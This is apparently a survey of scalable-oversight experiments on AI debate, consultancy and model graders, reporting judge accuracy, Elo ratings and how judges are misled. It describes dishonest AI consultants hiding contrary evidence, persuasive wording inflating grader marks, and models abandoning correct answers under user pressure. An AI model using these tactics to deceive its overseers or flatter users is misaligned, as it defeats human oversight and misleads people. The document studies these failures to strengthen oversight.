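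In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, only reasoning helped models both keep right answers and correct wrong ones, and it did so only on some questions. They asked models to work through each problem step by step after hearing the group's answer. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer, this raised the share of right answers that models kept from 71% to 78% and the share of wrong answers they corrected from 63% to 73%.

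In subjects that depend on recall, neither figure changed much. Reasoning also did not beat the ordinary trade-off on a set of very hard science questions. Those answers can be derived in principle, but the models got only 37% right, and a derivation the model can't complete gives it no information about whether the group is right.

Huang and Zhang found the same pattern in newer models, using arithmetic problems that require tracking two changing numbers through a series of steps. When a user stated the opposite answer with fair confidence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 51 points more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one. When the user only mildly questioned the answer, the difference was 65 points. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, faced with a confident opinion, was instead 17 points more likely to drop a right answer than a wrong one.

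The transcripts suggest that this is because Sonnet often recalculated when challenged, while Haiku mostly changed its answer without recalculating. Sonnet showed its working in 15% of replies when there was no objection. Under most kinds of polite pressure this rose to between 70% and 91%, and the great majority of those replies ended with the right answer. An ordinary flip rate counts any changed answer, so it would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's unchecked changes.

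This is as close as these studies come to a judge for whom objections favour the truth, and the user supplied no argument. The objection helped because it prompted Sonnet to check a problem it could solve. Sonnet corrected wrong answers less often when they came with faulty working than when they were stated alone. Huang and Zhang gave it derivations containing one deliberate error, presented as its own earlier work. When the user disputed the answer, Sonnet corrected the faulty derivation in 57% of replies to one objection and 38% of replies to another. It abandoned a sound derivation in only 6% and 4%, so it still favoured the truth by a wide margin.

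Evidence on frontier models using their full reasoning is still limited. Nine of Huang and Zhang's eleven models ran without visible reasoning. In the legal study, more reasoning made models less persuadable in 19 of 30 one-sided comparisons, not much more than half. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) finds that a reasoning model under pressure can work out the right answer and still give the wrong one. More reasoning alone would not fix that, although an overseer who read the reasoning as well as the verdict might notice the contradiction.

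### Grading an answer the judge could not have given

Developers often use language models as graders, to read a finished answer and decide whether it is right. Unlike a debate judge, a grader usually doesn't hear from an opponent who can point out mistakes. Hwang and colleagues found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) that persuasive wording can inflate the marks language models give to wrong answers, and that using a larger model does not reliably prevent this.

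In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues tested whether a language model can grade answers to questions it can't answer itself. They compared model graders' verdicts with human labels that marked 1,200 model-written answers as correct or incorrect. A grader's ability to mark an answer depended strongly on whether it could answer the question itself. Its overall agreement with the human labels could look high because it did well on the questions it could answer, even though it struggled on the rest.

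That is a serious limitation for scalable oversight, because a weaker judge will often be unable to answer the question alone. Many of the answers in this test evidently included nothing the grader could check, though checking a solution can be easier than finding one, as with a completed sudoku.

Giving the grader a correct answer written by a person helped a great deal. With good reference answers, the small Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the human labels more closely than the much more capable GPT-4o did with answers written by a model. But someone who knows the answer has to write the reference, so this method can't be used for questions that no person can answer.

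## Debates in which the judge cannot see the evidence

Debate is meant to let a judge decide without a reference answer by hearing two opponents who both know more than the judge does. The best-known experiments create this gap artificially by letting the debaters read a text that the judge never sees. Most of them also keep the same judge while making the debaters stronger, so they test whether the judge picks the correct answer more or less often as the debaters improve.

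### A story the judge may not read

Most of this work uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Debate researchers usually choose its science-fiction stories, which are about 5,000 words long. When the set was built, some readers answered after 45 seconds with the text and others had no time limit. Researchers prefer the hard questions, which most of the hurried readers got wrong and the unhurried readers got right. Each question has four possible answers, but for a debate researchers keep only the correct one and the wrong one that readers found most tempting.

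Withholding the story prevents the judge from looking up the answer and ignoring the debaters. It also puts the judge in roughly the position of someone supervising an AI system that has read far more than they have. Fiction suits this setup because general knowledge is little help with an invented plot.

A judge with no access to any of the story would be easy to deceive, because a debater could make up events. Debaters can therefore quote the story, and software checks the quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a program that looks for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge sees each quotation marked as verified or unverified and is told to trust only the verified ones. Verification shows that the words are in the story, but not that the debater interprets them correctly.

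### Written debates that did not help

The first experiments found no clear benefit from showing judges the debaters' arguments. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story, so the evidence was hard to find but not completely hidden. Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and both sides' quotations. Adding the arguments gave no clear benefit.

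The two arguments in this experiment did not respond to each other, which removes much of the point of a debate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals, gave judges up to five minutes for each judgement and let them abstain. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The differences were not statistically significant. Two people rated a sample of the arguments and scored those for the right answers higher on average, so the right answers seem to have had better arguments without this helping the judges.

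One question was about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove that, so a judge who can't search the text has to decide whether to believe the opponent who points out the absence.

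### Practised debaters

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the story completely from the judges and used better debaters. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Debaters responded to each other over several rounds. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, but each extra round carried a small penalty. They learned the right answer after each debate. The researchers also ran debates and consultancies with OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of the human persuaders.

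| Persuaders | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

In 91% of debates, the judge first put the chance that an answer was right at between 45% and 55%. The judges' 84% accuracy was therefore a large improvement on guessing, even though the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

Several differences could explain why this experiment succeeded where the earlier ones had failed. The debaters were more skilled, the judges could question them, and judges with no access to the story had more to gain. The baselines also differed. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with quotations from both sides, while Michael and colleagues compared it with a single consultant who defended the wrong answer half the time. The results don't contradict each other, because debate could easily be better than one unreliable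 consultant and no better than a balanced set of quotations.

The table also suggests that more skilled persuaders help judges in debate and harm them in consultancy. People debated better than GPT-4, which often repeated quotations it had already used, and judges were more accurate in the human debates. Human consultants were also better at deceiving judges, persuading them of wrong answers 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. However, GPT-4's results did not differ significantly from those of either human condition, and the researchers added the consultancies and AI debaters partway through the project. This experiment alone is therefore weak evidence that persuaders' skill has opposite effects in the two procedures.

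### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

Khan and colleagues tested that idea by making language models more persuasive in small steps. Their main method, best-of-N selection, requires no retraining. A debater writes several versions of its next argument, for example 16. A second model, which has not seen the story, reads each version alongside a stock reply from the opponent. The researchers extract the probability this model assigns to the debater's answer, and the version with the highest probability goes into the debate. The process never uses the correct answer, so it selects only for persuasiveness.

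The strongest debaters used GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, and chose each argument from 16 versions. Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds and had the same total word limit. The human results come from 21 judges who had passed training and selection.

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The consultancy figures give equal weight to consultants defending right and wrong answers. Doubling the accuracy and subtracting 100 therefore gives the truth advantage for consultancy as well as for debate. For the model judge, this advantage was 8 points in consultancy and 52 in debate. For human judges, it was 56 points in consultancy and 76 in debate.

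A model judge that could read the story got 92.5% of the questions right, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between judging without the story and judging with it. The estimate of the benefit for people is less precise, because their unaided accuracy was measured on a separate set of 24 questions. People's confidence also helped predict their accuracy. In debates without questions from the judge, they were at least 75% sure of their verdict on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

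### Separate ratings for right and wrong answers

Judge accuracy does not show whether a stronger debater has become better at defending the truth, at lying, or at both. To find out, Khan and colleagues used Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts win rates into points on a single scale. The expected win rate depends only on the difference between two ratings:

Chance that the first debater wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((second rating − first rating) / 400))

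GPT-4-Turbo selecting from 16 versions had an overall rating of 141, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with the same selection had −60. The 201-point difference means GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of debates between them if each model defends right and wrong answers equally often.

Khan and colleagues then gave every debater two ratings, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong answers:

Chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's wrong-answer rating − debater's right-answer rating) / 400))

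The ratings below are invented.

| | Weaker debater | Stronger debater |
|---|---|---|
| Rating when defending right answers | 30 | 200 |
| Rating when defending wrong answers | −30 | 40 |
| Difference | 60 | 160 |
| Judge accuracy when it debates a copy of itself | 59% | 72% |

The stronger debater is 70 points better than the weaker one at arguing for the wrong answer, but 170 points better at arguing for the right one. A debate between two copies of the stronger debater is therefore more likely to end with the right verdict than a debate between two copies of the weaker one.

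The two sides must still be evenly matched, as Irving and colleagues required in 2018. If the stronger debater defends the wrong answer, the formula gives the right answer only a 49% chance of winning.

Khan and colleagues found the same pattern as in the invented example. They ran a tournament on 291 questions with 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection. The selection process never used the right answers. Even so, debaters had higher ratings when they defended right answers, and the difference was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall. When debaters argued against copies of themselves on a separate set of 400 questions, judges were also more accurate if the debaters were more persuasive.

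### Why better consultants misled the judge

In consultancy, the same selection process made the judge less accurate. It helped consultants who defended wrong answers more than those who defended right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had already made the models good at arguing for right answers and poor at arguing for wrong ones, so they had more room to improve at lying.

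That explanation should apply to debaters too, so the opponent probably accounts for the difference. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong verdicts by human judges, and often found more than one cause for an error. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. When a consultant offered no contrary evidence, the judge couldn't tell whether it was hiding some or there was none to find. In 67% of the debate errors, the debater defending the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

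Greater skill should make a consultant better at hiding evidence and an honest debater better at finding it. In the theory of disclosure, a rival dealer protects a naive car buyer in the same way. But the dishonest debater also becomes more skilled, so the honest side is not guaranteed to keep gaining more.

Tests with weaker models showed that the result partly holds for people. Human judges were less accurate when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo debated than when GPT-4-Turbo did, and the weaker models were less persuasive as consultants. But the two weaker models produced very similar results, even though their ratings were 139 points apart, compared with 62 points between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Those ratings came from model judges, so what persuades a model is only a rough guide to what persuades people.

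Best-of-16 selection also applies less pressure than training a model to win. Selecting from 32 versions gave GPT-4-Turbo no further benefit. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that debate still beat consultancy when researchers trained the debaters through self-play.

### Four judges reading the same transcripts

Khan and colleagues also gave the same transcripts to four model judges: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Mixtral 8x7B. All four were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. More capable judges were clearly more accurate than weaker ones in debate but only slightly more accurate in consultancy, where even a good judge cannot see what the consultant leaves out.

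The researchers compared three of these judges on the tournament debates. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate at every level of debater skill, and stronger debaters made all three judges more accurate. The better judges also responded more to differences between debaters. In one match, the most heavily selected version of GPT-4-Turbo debated a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and each defended both answers. The GPT-4-Turbo debater won 70% of the time with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, 75% with Claude 2.1 and 82% with GPT-4-Turbo. When a judge can't tell good arguments from bad ones, the honest side has less chance to benefit from having the better case.

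Some of the judges' weaknesses were unrelated to evidence. They favoured longer arguments, so Khan and colleagues set strict word limits. Judges sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did this most often. It also became much less accurate when debates lasted more than two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo did not.

Taking a majority vote over several verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo raised its accuracy by about 4 points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting can't help when most of the verdicts rest on the same misleading evidence.

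### The same contrast with images

In 2026, experimenters tested the contrast without language, using a new version of the 2018 game in which debaters reveal parts of an image. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only four of an image's 36 blocks. The persuader proposed an answer and chose blocks to support it. In debate, an opponent chose half of the revealed blocks to undermine that answer. The experimenters could vary the persuader's strength from choosing blocks at random to playing perfectly against this judge.

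The table shows how often the persuader's own answer was correct. In this game, the persuader puts forward whichever answer it expects the judge to favour, so it answers honestly only when it expects an honest answer to convince the judge.

| Images | Random blocks | Strongest consultant | Strongest debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits altered to remove simple statistical cues | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
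| Colour photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |

The consultant's answers became less accurate as it grew stronger, by 3 to 23 points across six sets of images. In debate, accuracy stayed within about 4 points of its starting level. An opponent prevented the damage that a strong consultant does, as in the reading task, but here stronger debaters brought little or no improvement. At its best, debate was less than 3 points more accurate than choosing the blocks at random.

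The judge in these tests had learned only from random blocks. When the experimenters instead trained judges on blocks that persuaders had chosen, consultancy worked about as well as debate, reaching 94.4% on the handwritten digits against 94.1% for the best form of debate. So in this game, having an opponent mainly helped judges who had not learned how persuaders behave. Human overseers may be more like those judges, because nobody can train them on thousands of persuasive arguments about questions whose answers are unknown. But the judge in this game has no reasoning or arguments to assess, so the results are weak evidence about debates in words.

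### Debaters who believe what they argue

In the reading task, the debater defending the right answer could usually see from the story that it was right. The truth advantage might come partly from models arguing better for what they believe. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this using 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question several times and in different wordings, kept only the questions that every model answered consistently, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated both sides of each question before a less capable judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

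All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended what they believed, and the same pattern appeared in the consultancies. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Another plausible explanation for the result is that the debaters and the judge favoured the same side. Some of the dilemmas, such as whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go, had an answer that most people would find easier to defend. In debates where both sides spoke at once, the judge chose the same answer in 84.5% of its verdicts on an average question, regardless of which models were arguing and which side each one took. Much of the advantage could therefore come from the question rather than from the debater's belief.

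Carro and colleagues had GPT-5-chat compare individual arguments without knowing what the debating models believed. It tended to rate arguments that contradicted a model's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. A different model had judged the debates, which may explain some of the discrepancy between these ratings and the debate results. The discrepancy also suggests that an argument can look better in isolation and still lose a debate.

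Without right answers, the experiment cannot show that judges moved towards the truth. If sincere belief does make a debater more persuasive, it would help the truth only when the debater's beliefs are correct, because a system that was sincerely wrong would have the same advantage.

### Whether verified quotations decide the outcome

Critics could object that verified quotations give the honest side a built-in advantage in the reading task. The correct answer comes from the story, so genuine passages will usually support it better than the wrong answer, and the software stops the dishonest side from making up quotations. On this view, the experiments show what happens when a judge has reliable access to evidence, but reveal little about the judge's reasoning.

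Much of the evidence supports this objection. In both debate and consultancy, Khan and colleagues' model judge was less accurate with the arguments alone than with arguments and quotations together. It was most accurate with the quotations alone, as Parrish and colleagues' judges had been. In a survey of Khan and colleagues' human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. In these tests, the persuaders' arguments seem to have helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

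Verification alone does not explain the results. Consultants had the same quotation system, yet the model judge scored only 54% with them, compared with 76% in debate. In the image game, every block was genuine, but a strong consultant still misled the judge by choosing which ones to show. Judges were protected by the combination of evidence that nobody could forge and an opponent who knew what the other side had left out.

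The judge's reasoning also mattered, since the four models differed in accuracy when given identical transcripts. Verifying quotations helps only if the judge takes the results into account. With Khan and colleagues' first instructions, the model judge gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones. It started to discount the unverified ones only after the researchers rewrote the instructions to stress the difference.

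The objection is most convincing as a limit on how far the results apply. These experiments made debaters stronger mainly by letting them read something the judge could not, and Khan and colleagues found no similar benefit on most tasks where the judge could see everything. Their debaters were also models from companies that train for honesty, and they sometimes conceded when defending a wrong answer, so a system that lied readily and skillfully might do better.

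Many questions also lack a text that would settle them. An AI system may have learned something in training that it cannot trace to a source. Even in the reading task, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the debate errors, and the story only implied it in 14%.

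## Debates in which the judge's own ability varies

Some debate experiments limit the judge by hiding a story, but the supervisor of an advanced AI system may have all the relevant evidence and still be unable to follow it. Testing whether more capable judges reach the correct answer more often after a debate requires comparing judges of different ability, preferably on questions where they can see all the evidence. Khan and colleagues compared four models as judges, but mainly on one reading task.

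### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested four judges of differing general capability on nine tasks, with 128 questions per task. Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model from 2024, played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

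It also varied the judge's access to evidence. In three of the nine tasks, only the debaters could read an article relevant to the question. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The last task used images, and only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge it.

Debate beat consultancy across all the tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant defended a wrong answer half the time. The unaided baseline is a harder test. The table leaves out the image task, where debate made no significant difference.

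| Judge | Debate compared with no help, article withheld | Debate compared with no help, judge sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = .037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = .1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

More capable judges were generally more accurate, but they did not benefit more from debate. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from the arguments, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had little to gain from debaters no stronger than itself. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 best represent a person overseeing a stronger system. When these two judges had all the information, debate helped only GPT-3.5, and only slightly.

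All four judges did best when they could read the article themselves. That includes Gemma 7B, which gained nothing from two stronger models debating the article.

Telling judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either made no difference or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weaker judges trusted their own reasoning over the debaters' better reasoning. They also point out that developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly, which may give an advantage to the baseline in which judges answer without a debate. Models with some training in judging debates might benefit more from them.

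Kenton and colleagues' experiment only weakly supports Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters help judges reach the right answer. All five rated debaters were more persuasive when they defended right answers. That advantage grew slightly with the debaters' skill when the judge could not see the article, but showed no clear trend when the judge could see everything.

### When the persuader chooses its own answer

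Assigning a consultant a random answer is artificial, since a real AI system would normally argue for whatever it believed. Kenton and colleagues therefore picked out the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini Pro 1.5 would have given by itself. In these sessions, judges were as convinced when the consultant's answer was wrong as when it was right.

The truth advantage in these sessions was therefore close to zero. A developer who rewarded the consultant for convincing these judges would reinforce its mistakes about as strongly as its correct answers.

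Adding an opponent changed which errors the judges made. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it would have chosen and the other defends the alternative. Compared with open consultancy, which has no opponent, judges in open debate were somewhat less accurate when the first debater was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same when judges could see everything, but open consultancy was more accurate when they could not see the article. A developer who mainly wants to know when a strong model is mistaken would still prefer debate.

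Judges may have struggled with wrong consultants partly because the questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 got wrong were probably hard for the judges too. But question difficulty can't explain the difference between open consultancy and open debate, because both used the questions on which Gemini Pro 1.5 had made the same choices.

### General ability and skill at judging

Four judges are too few to draw a curve. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used 13 models, each as both judge and debater. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and pick the better one. They gave each model two further Elo ratings, one for judging debates and one for debating. As in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judges varied in general capability.

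Engels and colleagues propose that skill at any such task depends on general ability in three phases. Below some minimum ability, a model can't do the task at all, and small improvements make no difference. A toddler who gets slightly cleverer still loses every game of chess. Above the minimum, skill rises steadily with ability. Eventually it levels off, as it does in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw however clever they are. For a model of general ability g, with a lower threshold g₁ and an upper threshold g₂:

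- Skill = floor, if g ≤ g₁
- Skill = floor + slope × (g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
- Skill = ceiling, if g ≥ g₂

All three phases appeared in a simple counting game, in which players take turns counting up by one to four and try to reach 21 first. This is evidence that such curves exist, but it does not show where the thresholds are for judging debates.

More capable models were better judges on three of the four sets of questions: common misconceptions, the QuALITY stories and artificial logic problems. More capable debaters were no better at getting judges to choose wrong answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, judges' and debaters' ratings mostly stayed flat as models became more capable. Kenton and colleagues had noted that models may be able to answer BoolQ questions without the passage, which would leave little for a debate to add.

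The flat line for debaters offers limited reassurance, because a better debating model improves both the honest and dishonest sides, and those gains can cancel. The result does not show what would happen if the dishonest debater were stronger. The judges' rising line is also ambiguous, since a judge that ignored the debate and answered from memory would earn a higher rating too as its knowledge improved.

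Engels and colleagues also estimate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time across a gap of 400 rating points. At that gap, people would be expected to prefer the stronger model's reply about 91% of the time. The 51.7% was calculated rather than measured, and it assumes nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a stronger one, until the chain reaches the target. The chain works only if every link does. For example, a chain of two links that each worked 72% of the time would work about 52% of the time.

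The 51.7% figure is barely better than chance, because the calculation uses whatever number of links gives the best result, and a judge who flipped a coin would get through a single link half the time. The figure is also an extrapolation, since the strongest and weakest models in the experiment were only 274 points apart. Each question set had only 20 questions.

### Objections as testimony or as claims to check

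How a judge handles an objection may matter more than its general capability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helps when the judge checks what the critic says. The full experiments are in their paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their procedure, one model (the proposer) answers a question and defends its answer. A second copy of the model (the critic) decides whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is right. Consultancy is the same procedure without the critic.

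The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. Scores in the table are macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last column is the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some of its own checking.

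| Debaters and judge | Task | Judge solves alone | Score, consultancy → debate | Wrong answers endorsed, share of all questions | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, judged by 35B | Code | 65% | 0.692 → 0.833 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | 0.766 → 0.906 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | 0.615 → 0.773 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
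| gpt-oss 120B, judged by 20B | Code | 59% | 0.777 → 0.791 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, judged by Qwen3 4B | Code | 52% | 0.741 → 0.739 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, mostly by reducing the rate at which judges approved wrong answers, which fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Judges rejected right answers about as often as before. This pattern is useful for training because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for a mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

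A judge evidently doesn't need to be able to solve a problem to recognise a flaw in an answer to it. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the puzzles by itself and still gained a lot from debate, while gpt-oss 20B solved 59% of its programming problems and gained nothing. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributes the split to two conditions. The critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can from the answer alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony.

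In one successful debate, the proposer wrote a program to build a tree in which certain numbers add up to a given total. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total for n points is 2n − 1, and that the program accepted totals below that. The judge worked this out itself, then made up a test that neither debater had tried, which the program failed.

In a debate judged by gpt-oss 20B, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong result when the input was zero. The judge could have checked this by reading three lines of code. Instead, it described a line that handled zero, which the program did not contain, and approved the answer with 99% confidence.

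The explanation is plausible, but five pairings can't establish it. In both pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge and the judge also stopped checking, so nobody can tell which condition mattered. Another language model read the transcripts and produced the figures for checking, and no person confirmed its labels.

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections in the comments on Elasky and colleagues' post, including that macro-F1 might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues replied by showing that plain accuracy had also risen by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairings.

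The other objection was that the procedure is not an adversarial debate. The critic may agree with the proposer, and nobody assigns either a falsehood to defend. The results therefore show how judges handle honest mistakes by stronger models, but they are much weaker evidence of how judges handle a model that is trying to mislead them.

### The same transcripts before a stronger judge

One part of this work comes close to isolating the effect of the judge. A stronger model judged the programming transcripts from Qwen3.5 122B, with the arguments unchanged. Simpler instructions for the judge were also tested at both sizes.

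| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5 122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5 122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 |

With the original instructions, upgrading the judge raised its score by 0.113 in consultancy, where it hears one side, but by only 0.004 in debate, where it hears both. In the three successful pairings, judges that heard a critic scored within about 3 points of the critic itself. Debate seems to have brought the weaker judge up to the critic's level but no higher. To improve further, a judge at that level has to become better than its advisers, which would make them unnecessary.

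The judge's instructions explain about half of the original benefit of debate. With simpler instructions, the gap between debate and consultancy fell from 0.14 to 0.07 for the smaller judge. For the larger one, it fell to 0.02 and was no longer statistically significant. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test before giving a verdict, which seems to have led the smaller judge to overrule correct answers. In one case, both debaters correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge claimed it had a bug in how it handled the start of a list, overlooking the line just above that prevented the bug.

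This comparison covers only two model sizes from one family. But the arguments were identical, so better persuaders can't explain the judge's improvement on one-sided transcripts.

### When the critic is wrong

A judge that copied a good critic would look skilful until the critic made a mistake. Elasky and colleagues therefore compared the judges' recall (roughly the share of answers they classified correctly) when the critic was right with their recall when it was wrong.

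| Debaters and judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B, judged by 20B | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5 122B, judged by 35B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, judged by Qwen3 4B | 0.78 | 0.52 |

They warn against comparing the rows, because a better critic makes fewer mistakes, and those mistakes are probably on harder questions. The comparison within each row has the same problem, since a judge would do worse on those questions even if it ignored the critic.

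Elasky and colleagues nevertheless think the judges were probably rubber-stamping the critic to a large extent. This is hard to reconcile with the 98% checking rate for the Qwen3.5 35B judge, whose recall fell the most. Both could be true, because the 98% covers only correct verdicts, and a judge can check superficially and still repeat the critic's mistake. The judge and critic also came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots. The researchers planned to test judges from other families.

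### When a few verified facts make things worse

If unreliable checking is the problem, giving the judge a reliable way to check claims should help. In a small 2026 study, an experimenter tested this by varying both the judge's size and its ability to check claims. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented worlds, three times per question, with one copy always defending the wrong answer. The debaters had a page-long description of the world. The judge could not see it, but could ask another model that had it a limited number of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text supported a particular claim.

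| Questions the judge could ask | Dishonest debater won, 70B judge | Dishonest debater won, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | Not tested |

The larger judge was far harder to fool at every level, but both judges did worse with a few checks than with none. The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without checks but wrong with some, and found two patterns.

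In the first kind of error, the judge asked about an essentially true claim by the honest debater, and the answering model replied "no". For example, in one text a government paid a penalty of 200 units of iron, and the judge asked whether it had paid "without dispute". The model should have replied that the text did not address this, but its answer of "no" made the honest debater look like a liar. About 60% of the larger judge's new errors were of this kind.

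In the second, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant claim the dishonest debater had made. The answer was "yes", and the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better case. This pattern accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors. A persuader could exploit it by surrounding one false conclusion with facts that are easy to confirm.

A better answering model could remove most of the first problem. Better lookup would not fix the second, which is a failure to work out which facts would settle the question. Something similar happened to the dermatology physicians who found a supporting passage for a wrong answer.

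This much harm is probably not typical. The larger judge knew nothing about these worlds, yet it made almost no errors before it could check anything, so the wrong side must have been easy to spot from the arguments alone. Checking could therefore add many errors but remove very few.

### People with strong beliefs

None of these experiments had human judges. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each participant judged several factual claims about the disease as true or false, discussed each claim with either one GPT-4o consultant or two opposing GPT-4o debaters, and then judged it again. The AI systems had reference sources to cite. The two groups differed in prior belief, which is not one of the four kinds of competence but could help or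 hinder all of them.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that final accuracy was higher in debate than in consultancy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones, though the difference for sceptical judges is not statistically significant. Compared with the judges' starting accuracy, debate helped both groups equally, by about 7 points. The difference between debate and consultancy is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy misled them.

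Across all sessions in their results, judges ended up agreeing with 84% of the consultants who defended the truth and 63% of those who defended a falsehood, which gives a truth advantage of 21 points. With debate, the advantage was 40 points. It was 26 points before the same judges heard any debate, so only debate increased it.

Mainstream beliefs gave little protection against a dishonest consultant. When the consultant argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges changed their answer 60% of the time and sceptical judges 39% of the time. These rates come from only 76 and 64 sessions, but they fit the earlier finding that people who consider themselves well informed are no harder to mislead. A person can be right about vaccines in general without knowing anything about the particular claim.

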